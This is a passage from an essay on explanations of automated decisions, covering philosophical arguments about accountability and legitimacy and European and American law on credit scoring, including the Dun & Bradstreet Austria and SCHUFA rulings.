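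Vredenburgh thinks accountability and representation require what she calls normative explanations, which give the rule and the main reasons in its favour. For agency, she thinks people need to know the rules and what generally causes people to repay or default. The counterfactual in the bank's letter describes the model instead. Vredenburgh prefers facts about the world partly because they discourage gaming. An applicant who learns what helps people repay can become a safer borrower instead of just looking like one. But if the model's decision depends on something else, becoming a safer borrower may not get the applicant the loan.

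Giving everyone a useful explanation is hard. Detailed explanations are too complicated for most people to use, simple ones may leave out what matters, and tailoring one to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes describing the general rules and providing free experts to help people use them. Welfare caseworkers often do this job. When Indiana tried automating its eligibility checks, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and could no longer phone a caseworker to ask which form or signature was missing.

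A general description of how a program works can be enough to expose its mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to earn $1,000 a fortnight all year. The benefits she had properly received while out of work would look like an overpayment. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debts without an explanation of their own case.

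Vredenburgh underestimates how hard it is to explain complex models. She says that computer scientists can easily approximate them with simple rules, but an approximation can give a false reason for a refusal, and she agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful. She does accept that some decisions can't be explained adequately this way. If the stakes are high, and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that prevent them from learning how to comply with the rules.

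### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power rather than the needs of the person refused. Officials and companies now use computer systems to set and enforce rules for large numbers of people, which he regards as a form of governing. Governing well isn't enough to make their power legitimate. They must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern, and members of the community must be able to find out whether they do.

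Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, none of them can show that they have the right to issue fines. He argues that they lack the authority itself, not just proof of it, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. They needn't explain every decision, but they must be able to explain any of them in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. They should be able to say which rules the system applies, which data its developers used, and who is responsible for it. They should also know whether a tiny change in the input, or a switch to an equally accurate model, would have reversed the decision. The rule lists disagreed about the 23-year-old defendant, so a court that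 relied on one of them would have to admit that switching to another could have reversed its prediction.

Lazar says that none of this requires a detailed technical account of an opaque network, and that we already have the technical ability to provide the explanations he asks for. That is plausible for explanations of the rules, the data and who is responsible. But he also wants evidence that a system decides "for the right reasons", which is much harder to get. Even with access to a network's internals, researchers often can't establish why it gave a particular answer.

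His argument also applies more clearly to a welfare office than to a bank, since an applicant can usually try another bank. But if most banks use the same credit agency's score, she can't avoid it by going elsewhere, so the agency is closer to governing her.

### Rules that can be read but make no sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two things people may mean when they complain that they can't understand a model's decision. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for anyone to grasp. It is nonintuitive if people can grasp the rules but can't see why they should hold. For instance, one study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed in their jobs longer. A manager could apply this rule in seconds, but it isn't obvious why the choice of browser would be related to staying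 in a job. An executive at the company involved guessed that people who change their browser are the sort who make active choices.

Being able to compute a network's output doesn't mean we understand it, and even a rule we understand may not be justified. The bank's statement that frequent movers have defaulted more often is clear, but it only reports a pattern. These people may have unstable incomes, or their bills may go to old addresses, in which case the bank could send reminders by email. Even a pattern the bank understands may be a bad reason to refuse someone. Some people move to escape a violent partner, and the bank might decide it shouldn't penalise them for this, however well the rule predicts default.

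Selbst and Barocas think people usually rely on intuition to judge from an explanation whether a rule is sound. This worked for the pneumonia model's asthma rule, but if the rule had been about skin cancer, doctors might not have known what to make of it. Intuition is also easily satisfied. While writing about the classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and realised the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

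Developers use machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so some strange rules will be valid. One policy would be to keep every rule that isn't obviously wrong. The legal scholar Pauline Kim instead proposes forbidding rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage unless someone can explain why they work. Selbst and Barocas object that both policies still depend on whether someone can think of a good story. Selbst and Barocas would also require developers to record how they built the model, including which options they rejected and why. Such records could show whether the bank considered leaving out house moves and how much less accurate the model would have been without them. The records would show how much care the bank took, but a careful bank can still choose an unfair rule.

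Selbst and Barocas also criticise explanations that only help people get a better result next time. Such explanations leave the rules unquestioned and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects.

A decision can also have a justification that doesn't explain it. Suppose the applicant has large debts that would justify a refusal, but the model never used them. If the bank cites the debts, it defends the refusal without revealing how the model reached it. She still can't tell whether the model refused her for a bad reason, or whether it would also refuse someone else with the same debts.

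### Is it enough that a model works?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. As Lazar puts it, a patient would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain.

Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that many other uses of opaque models lack. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. He adds that legitimacy matters even when power is used well, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

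The contrast over testing is weaker for credit. A bank could approve a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, and count how many repay. But the bank and the applicant still want different things, because a wrongful refusal loses the bank some interest and may lose the applicant a home. A successful trial also wouldn't help an applicant whose file contained someone else's missed payment, since even a very accurate model could refuse her because of that error.

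Babic and Cohen (2024) also challenge the demand for explanations, arguing that post-hoc explanations don't deliver what their supporters promise. For example, an applicant who receives a LIME explanation learns which features mattered in LIME's imitation of the model, though she wanted to know why the bank refused her. This is a strong objection to treating any attribution table as an adequate answer. It is weaker against the counterfactual in the bank's letter, and it doesn't apply to a readable points table.

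Other critics object to making the right general. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary in the research group MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. It could be unnecessary for the refused applicant if she only needs to correct a false entry, since a copy of her file and a prompt correction might serve her better than an account of the model. But she would have little reason to check the entry unless she knew it mattered, and the file alone wouldn't help her dispute the rule.

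### The doctor and the bushy eyebrows

People can't always explain their decisions either. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose past patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Eric comes to her with shallow breathing at night, she diagnoses sleep apnea. He noticed her looking at his eyebrows, suspects they influenced her, and complains to the health authorities. Mary may not know whether he is right, and her behaviour offers little evidence. She may not even remember the earlier patients who gave her the bias.

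Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice, because an investigator can print out every step of a network's calculation. It is more useful that an investigator can also change the input and run the network again. If a network had diagnosed Eric from a photograph and a list of symptoms, an investigator could thin the eyebrows in the photograph to see whether the diagnosis changes. This test wouldn't work on Mary, because nobody can make her forget Eric before she diagnoses him again.

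John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. We accept a judge's written reasons without asking for an account of the judge's neurons, so it would be odd to demand an account of every weight in a model. The judge's written reasons may also be rationalisations produced after the decision.

Lazar answers that the explanations an institution owes don't depend on knowing anyone's private motives. The authorities can ask Mary which symptoms she recorded, whether she followed the usual procedure and whether she treats similar patients alike. If she says that she relied on Eric's breathing, they can check his notes and hold her to that standard with her next patient. They can also retrain or discipline her. These measures don't prove that the eyebrows had no influence, but they limit the harm such an influence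 can cause.

Institutions could meet most of these demands when they use a model, as Lazar accepts. They can record the procedure, compare similar cases and name the people responsible. A model can't take responsibility, but the hospital that chose it and the company that built it can. So our ability to question people is a reason to keep someone answerable for each decision, but it doesn't by itself show that a person should make the decision.

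The reach of models is still a good reason to be stricter with them. Eric can get a second opinion from a doctor who has never associated eyebrows with sleep apnea. But if every hospital uses the same network, the second opinion will contain the same mistake. Lazar similarly points out that, by choosing one definition of fairness over another, the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no individual could previously do outside the proper legal process.

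### Do explanations inform people or win them over?

People care about how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. Selbst and Barocas cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people may find a proceeding fairer and more tolerable if they think the procedure was just, even when they lose. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered proceedings less fair with an AI judge than with a human one, but that a hearing and an interpretable decision could narrow the gap.

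A study reported in November 2026 tested explanations directly. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the average answers on a seven-point scale:

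| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

The explanations had a clear effect, but people who received one were still slightly inclined to appeal. The researchers attribute the extra trust to a sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of that sense, accounting for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

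ResponseSource doesn't mention any test of whether participants understood the explanations, and the results suggest that understanding their own case mattered little. A general description of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the particular result, which lowered it by 0.93. People couldn't tell from the general description whether the court had made a mistake in their case. They might still have had a good reason to appeal less if it truthfully described a reliable system. But a reassuring description of an unreliable system would probably have a similar effect.

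The law journal article *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons for letting people contest decisions: it helps correct errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected may serve their dignity without helping to correct errors. If it discourages someone with a good case from appealing, an error is more likely to go uncorrected. Selbst and Barocas similarly worry that tools that let people adjust a complex model's inputs and watch the score change could "do more to placate than elucidate".

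Researchers could distinguish understanding from persuasion by planting a mistake in some of the rulings, such as someone else's conviction. An explanation that helps people understand should make them more likely to appeal a mistaken ruling and less likely to appeal a sound one. If it makes them less likely to appeal either kind, it has mainly persuaded them.

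## What does the law require when an automated decision affects someone?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest authority on EU law, ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to contest it. An explanation that makes people feel respected but doesn't help them challenge the decision would not be enough. The case began with a mobile phone contract for ten euros a month.

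### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy even for that amount. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind the assessment.

The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that everything it hadn't already told CK was protected as a trade secret. It had told her that the score gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The agency lost in October 2019 but sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information.

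CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court. The judges had to work out exactly what the agency should hand over, so they appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points

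The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal. A statement about equal weights is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain the refusal if the agency calculated the score behind it differently.

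### What the GDPR promises

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

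Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people about such decisions unprompted, and Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask. In both cases, people should get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble, so scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that this was the wrong question, because the rights together required an explanation in practice.

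### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court of Justice settled the argument by looking at the wording, context and purpose of Article 15. The different language versions of EU laws are equally binding, but they use different words for "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant and the Spanish one significant, while the English and German words can suggest that information is both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version one for principles, and the Court adopted both meanings.

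The context includes Article 12, which requires companies to provide such information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. On the purpose, the Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

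A company doesn't satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The clerk's 2.8 billion pages for one token of a language model would fail for the same reason, however accurate they were. But the Court also held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. A lender that uses a points table can comply easily, but one that uses a large neural network still has to find a short, true account of something that researchers often can't explain.

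The ruling does not require a proof that the score is the ideal answer, so Boche and colleagues' argument about computability doesn't excuse the agency.

The Court objected to giving a formula as the whole explanation. It did not say that the items on the expert's list must stay secret. CK can get her own data under the general right of access in Article 15, and the agency must explain why its two assessments of her differed.

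### "If your data had been different"

The Court suggested that a national court could find a credit profile sufficiently explained if the person is told how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her present address for longer.

Such a statement is short and, if the agency has run the calculation, true. But the agency chooses which counterfactuals to mention. CK could not tell from the sentence about her address whether the score also used her sex, although the Court requires an explanation that lets her understand which of her data the agency used. A single counterfactual therefore fits poorly with the rest of the ruling. A list showing how changing each item of her data would have affected the score fits better, though it would still miss effects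 that appear only when several items change together.

CK also cannot run the model herself. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, but the Court did not give her the list of scores that the expert thought she needed to check it. Those scores belong to other people, whose data the GDPR also protects. In practice, a regulator or judge will have to do much of the checking.

### When the method is a trade secret

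Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes data about other people.

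This makes it possible to test an explanation without publishing the model. A judge could have an expert compare the agency's short explanation with the secret formula, and then give CK only the explanation. This takes time and expertise, but it means that someone outside the agency checks its explanation.

American courts have dealt with secrecy in very different ways. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose pre-sentence report included risk scores from the COMPAS software. The software's owner would not disclose how it weighed the factors, and Loomis argued that this stopped him from checking the accuracy of information used against him. The court rejected the argument, noting that he could check his own answers and his public record, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence.

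The court forbade judges to treat the score as the deciding factor and required reports to carry written warnings, including one that the weights are secret. But a judge who reads that warning still doesn't know how much to discount the score. Loomis could have corrected a wrong date of birth, but he could not have found out how much the error had affected his score. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites the case as an example of courts accepting an unexplained score where the decision has a separate rationale.

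A federal court in Texas took secrecy more seriously in 2017. Houston's school district used secret software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and relied on the scores to decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' union argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because teachers could not check their scores. The district had acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's.

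The judge let the claim go to trial. He reasoned that the software company could keep its method secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for such decisions. The parties settled before trial, so there was no final judgment on the point, but the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The judge's reasoning is still useful. A public body that can't explain a score because someone else owns the method can choose another method.

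In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld, on several conditions, a law that allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on that algorithm alone. It must also control the program well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the program handled their case. The Council therefore concluded that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

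The ruling does not ban all machine learning. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, and an authority could approve each retrained version before using it. The requirement for a detailed explanation is harder to meet with such a network. The ruling also covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone, so it can miss cases in which officials merely approve what the computer recommends. Górski describes Dutch childcare benefits cases in which the authorities deferred to opaque risk scores because the "computer said so".

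### Did the score decide, or did the bank?

The same gap exists in credit. An agency such as SCHUFA calculates a score, and a bank decides whether to lend. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed this gap in a case against SCHUFA, C-634/21. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score already counts as an automated decision under Article 22. The credit agency must then provide the explanation. But a customer who is refused credit rarely knows how much the lender relied on the score, and German courts disagreed about how much she had to prove.

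In a case before the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), a credit agency had reported a "very critical risk" to three banks on a single day. The claimant argued that the agency's partners nearly always turn down people with bad scores. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, later found that six appeal courts, including Nuremberg's, had been too strict in the proof they demanded.

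The Federal Court of Justice gave its view on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes one of them. In 2023 SCHUFA sent the claimant a table of the scores it had reported about him over the previous year, with ratings for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probability that he would meet his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA didn't explain why.

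The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most affected a claimant's score and to explain the score's informative value. The Federal Court of Justice set this order aside and sent all four cases back. It found parts of the order too vague. It also held that the appeal court should have examined whether a company had relied on a score when it refused, ended or carried out a contract with the claimant. The duty to explain the calculation arises only if a company relied on the score in this way.

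SCHUFA therefore won its appeals, but the reasoning is less favourable to it. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, courts must presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA then has to present evidence against this. It can't rely on banks' legal duty to assess customers independently, because that duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice.

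Where the right does apply, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind each rating, how it weighs the types of data against one another, and any obvious puzzle, such as the variation between scores. A table of ratings from "++" to "–" is not enough. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written judgments that SCHUFA can't refuse simply by saying that an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, had set a similar standard a year and a half earlier, requiring a comprehensible account of which data affected the result, how, and with what weight.

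According to Pfitzer, the judges also held that the GDPR gives refused customers no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. SCHUFA may therefore have to explain how it arrived at a score of 2.13%, but it would not have to show that people with that score repay about 2% of the time.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can see how a score is calculated only after it has harmed them. She thinks this reduces a right of self-determination to a way to limit damage. The objection is strongest for the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform the person and never sends to anyone else. If Dresden confirms this, people may have no right to an explanation of the one score intended for them. They can still inspect their stored data and correct mistakes at any time, but without the weights, they can't tell before they apply for a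 flat or a loan which mistakes would matter.

### Newer rights in Europe

Two later EU laws add further rights. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a borrower doesn't have to show that a machine decided alone. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems, even if a human makes the final decision.

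| Provision | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | A machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic and the consequences |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same, where the company relies on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to give a view, and a review |
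| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation uses a listed high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The EU has postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems the article covers to 2 December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides such a right. Górski concludes that borrowers must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 86 will probably matter more to people refused a job or a public benefit.

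The Directive requires lenders to explain the "logic" of the processing, its risks, and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski finds these words as vague as the GDPR's. They could mean just a notice that the lender used AI, the general weight of each factor, the reasons for one refusal, or a set of formulas. Interpretations of the GDPR also differ. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights, but the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case wanted both the general weights and the reasons for the particular result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the Advocate General's view, since the judgment covers the result as well as the mechanism. The Directive's wording is similar to the GDPR's, so the judgment is a natural guide to interpreting it.

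### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must also be the factors the lender actually used, so the lender can't cite large debts if they played no part in the decision.

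However, the official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to give very short reasons. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The refused applicant in the earlier example, who had moved three times in five years, could guess what that meant, but she could not guess what was wrong if the lender's reason were an unlabelled score from a data broker.

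The commentary also suggests how to choose the reasons under a points system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two comparisons may give different reasons for the same refusal. The calculation is trivial for a points table because every factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't give each factor its own points, so a lender needs an attribution method such as SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group.

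In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders can't use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. This is close to the European rule that complexity is no excuse. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on a circular. Without guidance, lenders have less clarity about how the bureau will enforce that duty.

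### Does a lawful explanation help the person?

Górski thinks that many explanations comply with the law but are useless, and calls this "regulatory fiction". In earlier studies, lawyers who tried LIME, SHAP and similar tools were unsure what to make of the passages the tools marked as relevant. General weights can also mislead, because income might account for half the weight in a model overall even when credit history decided a particular applicant's case.

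Legal experts and practitioners in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) also found the explanations they were shown hard to understand and short of information. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) concludes that each legal basis it examined, from data protection to product liability, requires an explanation with different properties, so a method that suits one may not suit another.

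Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, who helped write that paper, have since reviewed the literature that tries to connect explanation methods with the law. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), they found that most of it fails to do so. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) attempts to make the connection by ranking methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. It also argues that a legal explanation need not suit each individual and can address an "average" customer. That may be enough for compliance, but such an explanation is likely to fail a customer with an unusual file.

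Górski proposes that institutions justify the decisions they base on automated scores. A Polish judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank that relies on a model's score should explain how the relevant law and contract terms apply to the facts of the case, and why it considers each kind of data relevant. It could do this without disclosing exactly how the model works.

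A justification would give applicants something to dispute, but it can't replace an account of the model. The Court of Justice asks for the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a justification written separately from the calculation, such as one that cites debts the model never used, would not meet that standard.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a more precise objection. They ask what would oblige a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose that it wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ. Then

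the decision it makes: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

the decision the applicant's true details warrant: approve if p(x) > τ

Here x is the applicant's true details and x̃ is what her file contains, while p is the true chance of repayment for people with given details and p̂ is the model's estimate. The two decisions can differ because the file or the model is wrong. Even a decision that is correct given her true details can be wrong about her, since she might repay despite a low chance of doing so.

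A counterfactual seldom shows that either has happened. Suppose the lender tells her that she would have been approved if she earned €100 more a year. She may object that two such similar applicants should get the same answer. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and the lender could restore consistency by refusing the richer applicant too. LIME might also show that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances. That looks like an error in the model, but the error may concern people slightly different from her and not affect her own refusal.

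Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give her better grounds. She could show that correcting a mistake in the file would change the decision, or that equally good models give different results for her, as the rule lists did for the 23-year-old defendant. She could also produce a fact outside the file that outweighs what is in it, such as the hospital stay that caused her missed payment. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

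The objection is right about explanations on their own. But to prove that a mistake changed the decision, she has to know what the model would have done with the correct entry, which is itself a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sets a similar standard, that the information must be enough to support a demand that the decision be revoked. A copy of the file doesn't show which entry mattered, and a counterfactual might name an entry that is correct, but together they can give her a case. The GDPR provides for both, as well as the right to tell a human about the hospital.

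*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and calls rights to explanation a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. That may be true of the largest networks, for which nobody can yet give the explanation that the Court requires. But it is a better reason to apply the right strictly than to give it up, because a lender that can't explain a network can use a simpler model. Górski himself reports that banks tend to choose simple models that are accurate enough, and that legislation is one of the main reasons organisations adopt rules on explanation. In a survey of AI in legal practice, where no duty to explain applied, effectiveness mattered more than explanation.

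Enforcement can also expose mistakes that a clear-sounding letter would not. CK's lawsuit showed that the agency's account of her credit standing contradicted the assessment used to refuse her. But she won her first court ruling in October 2019, and the Court of Justice didn't decide what it entitled her to until more than five years later. Few people would persist that long over ten euros a month. Data protection authorities can demand a company's formula without waiting for a customer to sue, and they could compare its explanations with its calculations for thousands of people at once.
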